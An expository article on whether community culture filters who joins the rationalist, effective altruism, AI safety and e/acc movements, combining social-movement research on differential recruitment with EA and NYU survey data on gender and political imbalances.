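# How community culture filters who enters AI safety and AI acceleration movements

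## What are these communities, and what is a cultural filter?

The rationalist community, effective altruism and the AI safety field are overlapping networks whose members took up the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence long before most computer scientists did. Effective accelerationism is a younger movement that formed in opposition to them and wants AI to advance as fast as possible. Each has its own beliefs and its own culture, including favourite texts, running jokes, a way of arguing and places where members gather. A person can accept the beliefs without ever liking the culture. How often that happens, and how far it determines who ends up working on AI, are empirical questions that a membership list cannot answer.

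### The four communities

The rationalist community formed around a few blogs in the late 2000s. Between 2006 and 2009 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, published a long series of posts, known as the Sequences, on probability, cognitive bias and habits of mind that lead to error. In 2009 he founded LessWrong, a forum that grew out of Overcoming Bias, the blog he had started with the economist Robin Hanson. Rationalists hold that people can learn to reason better by updating on evidence as Bayes' theorem prescribes and by catching their own biases, and that they should do so even when it is impolite or the conclusion is unwelcome. Many also believe that an AI more intelligent than humans could wipe humanity out. They meet on LessWrong, in the comments of Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, in shared houses around the San Francisco Bay Area and at Lighthaven, a conference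 campus in Berkeley. Nobody keeps a membership list, but two figures give some idea of the size of the community's core and its geographic spread. More than 600 people attended the 2025 edition of LessOnline, a yearly gathering at Lighthaven for bloggers and their readers, and Astral Codex Ten's *Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026* (2026) listed reader meetups in over 180 cities.

Effective altruism (EA) got its name in 2011 and took many of its arguments from the philosophers Peter Singer, Toby Ord and William MacAskill. Its adherents use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to help others most, and they give a stranger's interests the same weight as a neighbour's. The causes they have taken up include global health, farmed animals and risks to humanity's long-term future, including AI. They meet in university groups, on the EA Forum and at conferences called EA Global.

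The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs many of these programmes, has the best recent figures on size. *CEA is growing again* (Li, 2026) sorts the people who used CEA's programmes in 2025 by depth of involvement. About 58,000 had at least explored EA, 10,000 had engaged with it repeatedly, 4,900 had started to take substantial action, and about 2,700 held jobs that CEA classes as high-impact. Viewing three pages of the movement's introductory website was enough to be counted in the widest group. *EA Survey 2019 Series* (Moss) estimated that the whole community had 5,000 to 10,000 people worldwide. That is close to CEA's count of repeat participants, but the two figures use different definitions, so comparing them reveals little about growth.

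AI safety is the field that tries to prevent severe harm from AI systems. Alignment research, its technical core, looks for ways to make these systems pursue what people intend. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* traces modern alignment to Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he founded about 25 years ago. Academics joined slowly. In 2003 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published his thought experiment about a machine that turns everything into paperclips, and in 2016 the computer scientist Stuart Russell opened a research centre at Berkeley. But David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe". So for years the way into the field was through rationalist writing and EA money. Many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's essays with drawing them in,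 and some credit his novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with EA roots, estimates in *AI safety fieldbuilding* that the full-time AI safety workforce grew from a few dozen people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. Roughly 600 of them did technical work and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and related areas. This count covers organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety; a looser count would reach a few thousand. By 2026, most new AI safety papers came from researchers with no visible tie to the dedicated safety organisations or their funders, so the culture of the field's original core can explain only part of who works on AI safety now.

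Within that core, the groups overlap heavily. EA donors pay for much of the work. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, has put more than $205 million into the area since January 2024, according to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI models, has hired from Coefficient Giving, 80,000 Hours and the AI companies. Transformer also reports that almost every safety researcher in the Bay Area has close friends, colleagues or partners in the same office or at a leading AI company. Still, the groups don't overlap completely. Some rationalists reject the EA label, many effective altruists work on malaria or chicken welfare, and some people hedge by calling themselves "adjacent" to one or the other.

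Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began on Twitter (now X) in May 2022 with an announcement by the pseudonymous user Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon. That July, Jezos and bayeslord (2022), another pseudonymous founder, explained their thinking in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They base a philosophy of growth on the idea from physics that life arose as matter rearranged itself to draw energy from its surroundings. In practice, e/acc favours building, competition and learning by doing, and opposes efforts to slow AI down. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* observes that the movement is clearer about what it is against than what it is for, and that even its name is a jab at EA. The investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, were among those who took notice.

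E/acc members met in Twitter's live audio rooms. In one such conversation, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalled that the founders got to know each other there, talking about the meaning of life, and bonded over mocking effective altruists and AI safety. The two sides did hold different beliefs, but they differed less than the mockery suggests. The New Atlantis reports that both founders have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare but object to being guided by fear. Someone with moderate views on AI could plausibly have joined either camp, depending on which community they felt comfortable in. The movement's size is hard to measure because some supporters signal membership by adding "e/acc" to a display name.

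### What counts as a cultural filter

A cultural filter is any feature of a community's norms, tone, social ties or spaces that changes who takes part, among people who agree equally with its ideas. For example, two students might finish the same introductory course equally convinced that AI is dangerous. One enjoys having strangers criticize her comments on a forum, while the other finds it humiliating and gradually stops taking part. If the same thing happens with many such pairs, the forum's tone is acting as a filter.

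The definition can be put a little more exactly. Let *a* be how strongly a person agrees with the ideas, and *t* some trait, such as a taste for blunt argument. There is a gap in participation when

P(takes part | *a*, *t*) ≠ P(takes part | *a*, not *t*),

that is, when people at the same level of agreement take part at different rates depending on the trait. The gap is the work of a cultural filter if something about the community produces it. A student who cannot get a visa for California, or cannot live on a trainee's stipend, also agrees without taking part, but tone and friendships have nothing to do with it. Borderline cases are easy to find. A field that clusters in Berkeley because its members like living near each other has made a cultural choice, and the visa rules then do the excluding.

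Not every loss along the way is a filter. CEA's numbers fall from 58,000 people exploring to 2,700 in high-impact jobs, and most of that drop needs no cultural explanation. People read three web pages and were not persuaded, or were persuaded but already had a career they liked. Dropout would suggest a cultural filter only if its rate differed between groups of people who were equally persuaded.

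Such a difference can arise at five points on the way from stranger to long-standing member. The first is hearing of the group. Communities spread word through channels they have built, and each channel reaches a different audience. In a 2013 survey, for example, a quarter of LessWrong's users had found the site through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, a route unlikely to reach people who don't read fan fiction.

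The next stage is first contact, the thread, meetup or reading group where a newcomer finds out what the people are like. Evidence about this stage is thin because people who never get involved are hard to survey. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this difficulty, but thinks people rarely give up on AI safety after one bad impression. It also cites a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60 per cent of whom named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the most important influences on their path. The survey is good evidence that such projects bring people in, but it cannot show whom they put off, since everyone who answered had already entered the field.

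Joining, the third point, means becoming a regular who posts, attends events and calls the community "we". Sometimes organizers choose who gets in, as at EA Global, which admits only applicants who meet its bar. More often, people decide for themselves whether they belong.

Paid work is different because somebody else decides who gets it. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his new team, told Transformer that he has to check a stranger from scratch, whereas with someone he already knows "it's just so much easier". This favours insiders even without prejudice, since two applicants with the same skills and convictions will fare differently if only one of them goes to the community's parties.

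The last point at which culture filters people is in who stays. When colleagues, housemates and friends are the same people, members who fit in have many reasons to remain, while those who don't may get no break from the group after work. If some kinds of people leave more often than others, the group's makeup can change even if admission was entirely fair.

### Four histories behind one membership list

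Suppose a university has 1,000 students. Half enjoy blunt written argument (arguers) and half would rather avoid it (avoiders). A year after an AI safety group opens there, its list has 50 names, 40 arguers and 10 avoiders. Several histories could produce this list, including one in which the group's combative style drives avoiders away. The invented figures below show that history and three others, with arguers first and avoiders second in each cell.

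| What happened | Heard of the group | Agreed with its ideas | Joined | On the list after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cultural filter | 500 / 500 | 50 / 50 | 40 / 10 | 40 / 10 |
| Unequal appeal | 500 / 500 | 80 / 20 | 40 / 10 | 40 / 10 |
| Unequal awareness | 400 / 100 | 80 / 20 | 40 / 10 | 40 / 10 |
| Membership changes people | 500 / 500 | 50 / 50 | 25 / 25 | 40 / 10 |

In all four cases, 100 students agree with the ideas and 50 join. With a cultural filter, four in five of the arguers who agree join, but only one in five of the avoiders who agree do. With unequal appeal, half of those who agree join in both groups, but fewer avoiders agree in the first place. With unequal awareness, one in five of the students who hear the ideas agree and half of those join, again in both groups, but four times as many arguers as avoiders hear them. Posters in the other half of the campus would fix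 unequal awareness but not a cultural filter, because with a filter every avoider has already heard the ideas.

In the fourth history, entry is fair and 25 people of each sort join. Over the year, 15 of the avoiders pick up the group's taste for argument. Sociologists call this socialisation, meaning that membership makes people alike. The opposite explanation is selection, in which the people who entered or stayed were already similar. A cultural filter is one form of selection, but so are unequal appeal and unequal awareness, so proving selection is not enough to prove a filter.

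When people haven't heard of the group, the reason may be a cultural filter or something unrelated to the group's culture. If avoiders miss the news because members tell only their friends, who are all arguers, then the community's own ties are sorting people and a filter is at work at the first point. A lack of noticeboards on the avoiders' side of the campus would not count as a filter. The comparison has to include people who have never heard of the group but would agree with it if they had, and a survey of members or forum readers would miss them.

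Socialisation is the explanation that a careful researcher is most likely to mistake for a filter. In the fourth history, a survey at the end of the year would cover all 100 students who agree with the ideas, members or not. Fifteen avoiders have become arguers, so the survey would find 65 arguers, of whom 40 belong to the group (62 per cent), and 35 avoiders, of whom 10 belong (29 per cent). Because all the students agree with the ideas, this wide gap would look just like the effect of a filter, even though there was none. Only a record of what people were like before they joined would reveal the mistake. The problem does not arise for traits such as age and country of birth, which time on a forum cannot change. But vocabulary, diet, style of argument and even belief can change. A member who now thinks AI is the greatest danger of the century may have thought it merely interesting when he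 joined.

A definition that compares only people who agree equally can also err in the other direction and understate the effect of culture, because some people reject an idea when they dislike whoever brought it to them. An avoider might be put off by the tone of a first conversation and conclude that the worry about AI must be silly. The table would list her under unequal appeal, and the definition would leave her out, even though the community's manner drove her away.

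## What decides who joins a movement, among people who agree with it?

Most people who agree with a movement never do anything for it. Sociologists use the term "differential recruitment" for the question of why some sympathisers join and others don't. Since the 1970s they have studied it among peace campaigners, civil rights volunteers, environmentalists and opponents of abortion. They have generally found that the strength of a sympathiser's conviction predicts poorly whether she joins. It matters more whether she knows people who are already involved and whether the other people in her life object.

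Earlier scholars explained joining by the psychology of the people who joined. In *Beyond Structural Analysis*, McAdam (2001) recalls that he first met the academic study of movements thirty years before, in a university course on abnormal psychology. He was active in the anti-war movement at the time and was surprised to learn that scholars attributed politics like his partly to personal pathology. The theories of the time held that movements attracted isolated and marginal people. A younger generation of sociologists tested this and found roughly the reverse, with isolated people mostly staying out. Students at residential colleges joined anti-war protests at higher rates than students at commuter colleges, and in nineteenth-century Europe collective action tended to grow out of stable neighbourhoods and workplaces.

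### Four steps to a demonstration

The best-known attempt to count how many people agree with a movement but don't act on it comes from the Netherlands. In 1983 the Dutch peace movement called a mass demonstration in The Hague against the deployment of cruise missiles in the country. Klandermans and Oegema, two researchers at the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam, studied how ordinary people came to attend or stay away, and published their results in 1987. They reasoned that a person had to pass four steps to attend: sympathise with the movement, be reached by the campaign, want to go, and overcome any obstacles on the day.

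In the sample, 74 per cent opposed the missiles and 4 per cent attended, or about one opponent in eighteen.

Klandermans and Oegema argued that each step needs its own explanation and remedy. Publicity can inform sympathisers who have not heard about a march, but it does little for those who have heard and would rather stay at home.

The textbook chapter *Micromobilization* lists two requirements for a sympathiser to want to go. Sympathisers had to believe that marching would have some effect (few thought it would stop the missiles, but it might push the Dutch government to work against the arms race), and they had to know others who intended to go. The second requirement is a cultural filter in the full sense because it selects people through the movement's own social ties, whereas the first is a judgement about tactics that a person can make alone. The four-step count does not separate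 the two, but friends, relatives and neighbours did more than contact from a peace organisation to determine who intended to go, which suggests that social ties mattered.

Walgrave and Klandermans (2010) point out that nobody in the Dutch study took part unless the movement had reached them. The obstacles at the last step were ordinary ones, such as illness or work. The study is weak evidence of which obstacles mattered most, because 4 per cent of a local sample is a handful of people.

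Some people who intend to act never do, even when acting takes much less time and money than going on a march. Oegema and Klandermans found this in a later study, published in 1994, of a petition against the same missiles. Of the people who said they intended to sign, 18.2 per cent had changed their minds several months later, and 14.8 per cent of the rest never signed, so about 70 per cent signed in the end. Weak commitment partly explained both the changes of mind and the failures to sign. In addition, those who changed their minds tended to lack support from the people around them, while those who still intended to sign but never did tended to have no contact with anyone who had signed.

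Neither Dutch study reports in much detail why people said they held back, but a study from Pennsylvania does. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, residents set up an organisation to keep the plant shut and monitor the clean-up. Edward Walsh and Rex Warland found that only 13 per cent of the residents who shared these goals took part in its activities, and they asked the others why they had not. In the answers reproduced in *Micromobilization*, 26 per cent had not known the organisation existed, 8 per cent said nobody had invited them, 18 per cent cited family and personal preoccupations, and 7 per cent cited economic pressures. Answers that sound like a reaction to the group itself, or to groups in general, were less common: 9 per cent were against joining any group, 6 per cent disliked the organisation's tactics and strategies, and 2 per cent mentioned social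 pressure.

Taken at face value, these figures suggest that distaste kept away about half as many people as lack of contact did. They may understate distaste, because respondents know whether they have heard of a group but may not know, or may not admit, why it didn't attract them. Someone who found the organisers tiresome, for example, can tell an interviewer that she was busy.

A neighbour who had watched them decide might have given a franker account, but Walsh and Warland had only the residents' own word.

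### Recruitment through friends

In *Social Networks and Social Movements* (1980), the sociologists Snow, Zurcher and Ekland-Olson objected that most earlier work had tried to explain recruitment by the joiner's motives. They compared published accounts of how various movements recruited, and added their own material on students and a Buddhist movement. In all but one of the movements they compared, most members had joined through someone they already knew. The exception was Hare Krishna, whose devotees largely cut themselves off from outsiders and recruited strangers in public places. The researchers concluded that a person's chance of joining depends mainly on having a tie to a member and few ties that discourage joining.

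The idea caught on, and more than thirty years later *The missing link in the diffusion of protest* (Walgrave and Wouters, 2014) said that movement scholars widely believe mobilisation spreads through interpersonal networks.

The evidence has an obvious weakness, however. Researchers usually survey activists after they have joined and ask how they got involved. Suppose that 80 of 100 activists had a friend in the movement beforehand. To tell whether those friends mattered, one also needs to know how many sympathisers who stayed at home had such a friend. If 80 in 100 of them did too, the friends made no difference. McAdam calls this a problem of sampling on the dependent variable. He repeats a remark by the sociologist Roger Gould, who compared the finding that activists know other activists to noticing that plague victims have had contact with other plague victims.

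### The volunteers who went and those who did not

McAdam himself had found a way round the difficulty. In 1964, civil rights organisations ran Freedom Summer, a project that brought volunteers, most of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to register Black voters and teach in temporary schools. The work was dangerous. Three civil rights workers disappeared as the project began and were later found dead. Some accepted applicants never went. Their application forms survived along with those of the volunteers, and in 1986 McAdam used them to compare 720 people who had gone with 241 who had withdrawn.

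Everyone in this comparison had supported the cause strongly enough to apply for a risky summer in the Deep South, so opposition to it is unlikely to explain the differences between the two groups. The main differences McAdam found were that the volunteers belonged to more organisations, had already done more civil rights work, and had more and closer ties to other people who were going. Those ties could not have formed in Mississippi, because the applicants filled in their forms before the project began.

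In his 1988 book on the Freedom Summer project, McAdam reports that the volunteers were not appreciably more committed than the no-shows. He writes, "Attitudes dispose people to action; social structures enable them to act on these dispositions" (quoted in Milan, 2017, *Activism and social linkages*). This is about as close as the older literature comes to a direct test of whether something other than belief decides who takes part.

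It is still not an experiment, and two doubts remain. First, a student who had already picketed a segregated lunch counter may have cared more about civil rights than one who had not, in a way the application form did not capture. She would also have met other activists on the picket line. Her friendships in the project would then partly reflect her conviction, and a researcher who attributed her going to Mississippi to those friends would overestimate their influence. Second, only committed people applied, so conviction varied too little within the group to explain much about who went. Height, for example, is a poor predictor of success among professional basketball players, even though it has a good deal to do with who becomes one. McAdam found that conviction mattered little among people who had applied, but we cannot tell from this how much it mattered in getting them to apply.

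About a third of the volunteers had no such network, so ties don't fully explain who joined. Many volunteers were also free to go. *Micromobilization* reports, citing McAdam's book, that only 22 per cent had full-time jobs, most of them teachers with the summer off, and that fewer than 10 per cent were married and 2 per cent had children. Sociologists call this biographical availability. It is separate from a movement's culture, but it matters more when a movement expects its members to give up whole summers.

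### Ties that hold people back

A sympathiser has friends inside and outside the movement, as well as parents and perhaps a partner. In 1993 McAdam returned to the Freedom Summer applicants with Ronnelle Paulsen to ask what happens when these people disagree. By McAdam's later account, they concluded that joining depends on four conditions: someone specifically tries to recruit the person; she connects the movement with an identity that matters to her, such as Christian or socialist; the people who normally sustain that identity support the connection; and nobody who sustains her other important identities is strongly opposed.

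A minister might urge a devout student to go to Mississippi. If her congregation agrees that this is what a Christian should do, the first three conditions hold. Her parents can still stop her without changing her mind about segregation, because she is a daughter as well as a Christian. Counting her friends in the movement would not reveal her parents' influence. Paulsen and McAdam also found that past membership in activist organisations predicted later involvement only where the person had formed a strong identity linked to activism and had ties that reinforced it.

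Later work supports this. *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) uses the term "cross-pressure" for what union members face when they must decide whether to strike against an employer to whom they also feel loyal. *Actual, Potential, and Non-Participants* (Mercea, Santos and Hoffmann, 2024) cites research in which a partner's approval made a person distinctly more likely to protest.

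*Patterns of Movement Recruitment* contrasts scholars of political movements, who stress dense networks, with sociologists of religion, who hold that people convert when they have few social ties. Both can be right, because ties to members draw a person in and ties to sceptics hold them back. Someone new in town has few ties to sceptics. Members of a close-knit congregation have many ties, but few are to sceptics if the minister and most of the congregation join together. That is roughly what happened in Montgomery, Alabama, in 1955, when Black churches brought their members into the bus boycott and turned regular church meetings into mass meetings. The sociologist Anthony Oberschall named this bloc recruitment.

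It also means that a movement can lose sympathisers for reasons other than its members' behaviour. In practice, though, parents' objections are hard to separate from that behaviour. Parents object more to some groups than to others, and they have more to object to when a movement's members dress oddly or break the law.

### Joining first and believing later

Some people join a movement before they agree with it, contrary to what this section has assumed so far. Ziad Munson, a sociologist, interviewed anti-abortion activists in four American cities for *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2008) and found that many had held no firm view on abortion before they became involved. Some had considered themselves pro-choice. They typically met the movement through a friend or a church when their lives were changing, such as when they moved to a new city or started university. They began taking part,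 often because somebody asked them to, and their convictions hardened as they did so.

*Micromobilization* describes interviews with 34 women in another study that fit this pattern. Only 8 had become involved on their own initiative. Friends or acquaintances had recruited 13, husbands or boyfriends 3, and other relatives 10. Many of the women said they joined because of an ideological conversion, but most of them had converted after meeting people in the movement. First-hand accounts of joining any movement can therefore mislead, because members may sincerely cite a belief that they acquired inside it.

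Munson's finding is hard to reconcile with the first of the four Dutch steps. Klandermans and Oegema treated sympathy as a requirement for everyone who joins, and held that a campaign is unlikely to recruit people who do not favour its means or its goals. They and Munson may disagree partly because they studied different kinds of participation. A person who travels across the Netherlands to a political demonstration presumably has a view on the missiles, whereas a first visit to a church group takes very little commitment. Munson also followed people through years of involvement.

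Kristin Luker interviewed activists on both sides of the abortion conflict for a study published in 1984. She found that most pro-choice activists had been recruited by others, while pro-life activists had more often sought out the movement on their own. Many of her interviewees were early activists. McAdam points out in his critique of network explanations that few people have a friend in a new movement, so its first members must join for some other reason. Conviction probably matters more among founders and friendship more among those who join later, though neither study could show this.

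If Munson is right, some of what later looks like a difference in belief began with who felt at home at a first meeting.

### Group style

Network research does little to explain why one newcomer feels at home in a group and another doesn't, because it records that two people know each other but seldom looks at what happens when they meet. The sociologists Nina Eliasoph and Paul Lichterman tried to address this in *Culture in Interaction* (2003) with the idea of group style, meaning a group's recurring patterns of interaction, which rest on shared assumptions about what good participation looks like. They look at how a group draws its boundary with the wider world, what its members think they owe each other, and what kinds of speech members consider appropriate.

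Lichterman spent long periods with American environmental groups. Among the Greens, members were expected to speak for themselves and explain their politics through their own moral journeys, and they were wary of leaders. In a Black neighbourhood group that fought toxic pollution, members drew on church habits and spoke for a community they already belonged to. In *A Social Psychology of Protest*, van Stekelenburg and Klandermans use Lichterman's term for the Greens' kind of commitment, personalism, which they describe as a personal sense of political responsibility rather than an obligation to a community or group.

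Both groups opposed pollution, but members of one might still have stayed away from the other. A churchgoer might have found the Greens' soul-searching self-indulgent, and a Green might have thought the neighbourhood group deferential. Lichterman found that such differences also made it hard for environmentalists to build a multiracial alliance, even when they sincerely wanted one.

Even a warm, easy style can have this effect. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, notes that movements let members celebrate a shared identity through songs, rituals, symbols and common codes, and that militants often describe their organisation as a second family. Greater warmth among members may make it more obvious to a visitor that she isn't one of them.

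Group style is the idea in this literature closest to what people usually mean when they complain about a community's culture, but it has the weakest quantitative evidence. Eliasoph and Lichterman sat in on groups and observed them, which is a good way to learn how a style operates. Their fieldwork makes it believable that style turns some sympathisers away, but it doesn't estimate how many, and observing groups is a poor way to find out because most of the people repelled are absent.

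### Which findings have held up

Many studies have confirmed the importance of personal ties. By 2001, McAdam considered the finding so well established that he urged researchers to stop confirming it and find out how ties work. He thought people act to protect the relationships that give their lives meaning, and so tend to do what those closest to them approve of.

Near Three Mile Island, activists in two larger communities used existing friendship networks, but in two others a shared grievance brought people together without much help from established ties. The kind of tie that matters also varies. McAdam's volunteers had strong ties to others in the project, whereas *Black Networks Matter*, a study of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests, argues that weak ties and ties across social divides, among people outside the movement, turned a small provocation into a massive national mobilisation.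 An afternoon at a march near home takes less commitment than a summer in Mississippi, so an acquaintance may be enough to prompt someone to go.

Motives predict participation better than the early network researchers expected. A 2008 meta-analysis by Martijn van Zomeren and colleagues, which van Stekelenburg and Klandermans draw on in their 2013 review, confirmed that people are more likely to protest when they feel a sense of injustice, believe that protest can work, and identify with the group concerned. Feeling indignant mattered more than just judging that one's group was getting less than it should. Identification is the most relevant to culture, because two people can share a grievance but differ in whether they see the protesters as "us". But taking part can also create that feeling, so we can't tell from a correlation which came first.

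The evidence on biographical availability, or freedom from commitments such as work and family, is more mixed. Mercea and colleagues cite one study in which having a job or dependants made no significant difference to the odds of taking part, although married people protested less than those who were single or separated. In other research, such commitments made people less willing to protest, but among those already willing, they affected only women's participation.

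Mercea and his co-authors also surveyed 10,347 people in six European countries in 2022. About 20 per cent had been to a demonstration in the previous three years, 36 per cent had not but might in future, and 44 per cent fell into neither group. People with more activist friends were more likely to be actual or potential protesters, and so were members of organisations. The survey improves on surveys of marchers because its sample is large and includes people who stayed at home. But respondents reported their friendships and their protests at the same time, so some may have met their activist friends by protesting.

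To get the order right, a researcher has to contact people before the event and again afterwards. *The Mobilization Dropout Race* (Van Laer, 2017) did this for a national climate demonstration in Belgium, with data on 2,100 potential and actual participants. As Mercea and colleagues summarise this line of research, anger about the issue and a sense of personal influence distinguished the people who might be mobilised from those who would not be. Among the people who might be mobilised, those who had ties to friends, family and organisations, and who believed in what people can achieve together, were more willing to go. Whether they then went depended on a combination of motives and ties.

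## Do the people who join differ from the people who agree?

McAdam could compare volunteers who went to Mississippi with volunteers who withdrew because both groups had filled in the same form. The evidence on effective altruism and AI safety is cruder. Some surveys measure whether outsiders agree with the ideas, and others collect information about members, so the best available test is to compare the two. If women agree as often as men but make up only a quarter of the members, something besides agreement is filtering people by gender, and the community's culture may be part of it.

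### Sympathisers on one campus

In April 2022 three researchers surveyed students at New York University (NYU). They advertised it as a "Student Values Survey", leaving EA out of the title, and paid each student $20. They closed the survey after two days with 1,045 responses, then excluded anyone who had failed an attention check or finished in under seven minutes, which left 938. Women made up 58 per cent of the sample and 57 per cent of the university.

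Forty-one per cent of the students said they had heard of effective altruism (EA), but most of them could not explain it when asked. Many had apparently recognised the words without knowing the movement. Only 7.4 per cent of the sample clearly knew what EA was, and another 10.6 per cent gave vague answers that might have counted as knowing.

All the students then read a one-page introduction to the idea that people who want to do good should help as many individuals as they can, count strangers roughly the same as people close to them, and choose causes by reason and evidence. Average agreement was 4.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and a quarter scored 6 or 7.

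The researchers classed students as most sympathetic if they scored at least 5 on each of four measures: agreement with the text, interest in learning more, "expansive altruism" (willingness to give up time or money for people one will never meet) and "effectiveness-focus" (willingness to help the larger number even when that feels unfair). The last two were sets of questions about moral attitudes. Eighty-three students, or 8.8 per cent, met all four thresholds, and only 12 of them clearly knew what EA was.

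Students' backgrounds did little to predict whether they would agree. Agreement did not correlate with gender, politics or SAT scores. Arts and humanities students agreed slightly less than others, with correlations of about −0.1 (on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation).

Liberal and conservative students in the survey agreed with the text equally, but the 83 most sympathetic students were more liberal than the rest, with a correlation of 0.12. This is probably because the researchers required a high score on expansive altruism for that group, and liberal students scored higher on it.

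Many students agreed, but hardly any acted on it. About 63 per cent said they could imagine giving a tenth of their income to effective charities, a figure the researchers found implausible. Some 27 per cent said they wanted an EA newsletter. These students saw a sign-up link at the end of the survey, and 2.3 per cent of the whole sample clicked on it. At most two people then subscribed from an NYU address.

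By the university EA group's own numbers, about 175 of the 51,123 students enrolled at the time had taken part in it. If 8.8 per cent of all students were very sympathetic, there were about 4,500 of them, or roughly 26 for each participant. In the Dutch peace campaign, there were 18 opponents of the missiles for each person who marched.

At NYU, most of the sympathetic students who did not join EA seem never to have encountered it. Of the 83 most sympathetic students, 12 knew what EA was and 6 said they belonged to the group. Taken literally, these figures imply that about half of the sympathisers who knew of EA had joined, so its culture could have driven few of them away. But the numbers are tiny, and some students may have learned what EA is by joining. A student who met some members at a freshers' fair, disliked them and left might never have learned enough to define the term, and her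 survey answers would have looked like those of someone EA had not reached. The researchers raise this possibility, but their survey had no question that could test it.

The researchers also suspect that sympathisers who had not found EA are less proactive or less curious than those who had. Some evidence supports this. When students were shown a list of writers, podcasts and websites, some with no connection to EA, 39 per cent had heard of none of them, and these students were less likely to know what EA was. Some of them may agree with a page they are paid to read but never look for more on their own.

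### Who answers the EA Survey

The EA Survey has polled the movement's members online every year or two since 2014. In 2024 it received 2,078 responses, equal to about a fifth of the 10,000 people CEA counted as repeat participants a year later. Among those who stated their gender, 68.8 per cent were men, 26.3 per cent were women, and the rest were non-binary or described themselves in another way. Three quarters were White. Politically, 70 per cent placed themselves on the left or centre-left and 4.5 per cent on the right or centre-right. The average respondent was 32 and had first got involved at about 27. In February 2026, Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarised the views of roughly 1,850 of the 2024 respondents on where the movement's resources should go.

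A quarter of the respondents were vegan and another fifth were vegetarian. EA has argued for years about the suffering of farmed animals, so many of them may have given up meat after joining, and their diet isn't reliable evidence of who joins. Political views could also change after people join. Gender and race are more reliable evidence, as is the university a person attended, at least for those who finished their studies before they encountered EA.

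Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement, since there is no membership list to check them against. The survey's analysts suspect that loosely attached members answer less often. The sample also depends on where the invitation appears. In 2024, 29 per cent of respondents came from a direct email, 18.5 per cent from 80,000 Hours and 14.6 per cent from Astral Codex Ten, so a different set of adverts would have given a somewhat different picture of the movement.

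### How much likelier are men to turn up?

The two surveys allow a simple calculation. Suppose that *A*ₘ men and *A*𝓌 women agree with the ideas, and that a share *p*ₘ of those men and *p*𝓌 of those women join. The movement then has *A*ₘ*p*ₘ men and *A*𝓌*p*𝓌 women, and it follows that

*p*ₘ / *p*𝓌 = (men per woman among members) ÷ (men per woman among people who agree).

The first term, the ratio of men to women in the EA Survey, is 68.8 ÷ 26.3, or about 2.6. If as many women as men agree with EA, the second term is 1, and a man who agrees is 2.6 times as likely to be a member as a woman who agrees. The answer depends heavily on the second term, for which there are several possible estimates.

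| Who stands in for the people who agree | Men per woman among them | Men's chance of turning up, relative to women's |
|---|---|---|
| An even pool | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| All the NYU students surveyed | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| The 83 most sympathetic NYU students | about 1.1 | about 2.4 |
| Americans with high scores on both moral attitudes | 2.7 | about 1.0 |

The second row assumes that the NYU students agreed equally, so it uses the whole sample as the pool. The third row uses only the most sympathetic students. Being male had a correlation of 0.06 with belonging to that group, which is too small to be statistically significant and implies roughly 43 men and 40 women among the 83. Two groups can have the same average agreement but different shares of very keen people. Members presumably come from the very keen, so the third row is a better guide than the second.

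The last row comes from earlier work in which members of the same team developed the two attitude measures. They recruited 534 American adults through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Of the 75 who scored at least 5 on both measures, 73 per cent were men, compared with 54 per cent of the full sample. If those 75 were typical of the people who already held EA's values, EA would have about the same gender ratio as that pool, and there would be no gap for its culture to explain.

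This is the weak point of the calculation. In the American sample, women also agreed a little less than men with a summary of EA, whereas at NYU they agreed just as much. The NYU result deserves more weight because the sample was larger and because students are closer in age to EA's recruits than the American adults, who averaged 41. To qualify, students also had to agree with the ideas themselves, not just hold attitudes that tend to go with them. But NYU is one expensive university, and two thirds of the students surveyed there came through a link from another participant. The American sample gives some support to the view that EA's ideas simply appeal more to men.

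The study also measured agreement with only a single page, which mentioned cost-effectiveness, distant strangers, future people and animals but omitted most of what a member eventually hears. Students saw no criticism of EA and no rival view. Men and women might respond alike to the page but differently to a year of reading, in which case some of the 2.6 figure reflects disagreement that develops later.

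Differences in response rates between men and women could also distort the EA Survey's result, but they would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. If female members were only half as likely as male members to respond, the true ratio would still be 1.3 men per woman.

The calculation also combines every step toward membership, including whether a person ever hears of EA. At NYU, men rated their familiarity with EA slightly higher than women did, but women were just as likely to explain it correctly, so unequal awareness does not account for the gap there. It may do so elsewhere, because EA recruits through channels with very different audiences.

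The proportion of men in the EA Survey fell from 76 per cent in the first survey in 2014 to 66 per cent in 2022, then rose to 69 per cent in 2024. Women make up a larger share of people who joined recently than of people who joined long ago. That could mean that entry has become more even between men and women, or that women leave sooner.

### Politics and schooling

The political imbalance is far larger than the gender imbalance. The 2024 respondents included nearly 16 people on the left for each person on the right. EA recruits mostly from students and young graduates, who lean left, but surely not by 16 to 1. If agreement is unrelated to politics, the people who agree should have the same ratio of left to right as this population. Even if that ratio were 5 to 1, left-leaning sympathisers would be about three times as likely to join as right-leaning ones.

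In the American study, people with EA's values were more liberal than average. Those who scored high on both attitudes averaged 3.8 on a five-point scale from very conservative to very liberal, compared with 3.4 for the whole sample. That accounts for part of the imbalance. The rest could come from conservatives feeling out of place, EA recruiting at universities, or members' politics changing after they joined, and none of these surveys can separate the three.

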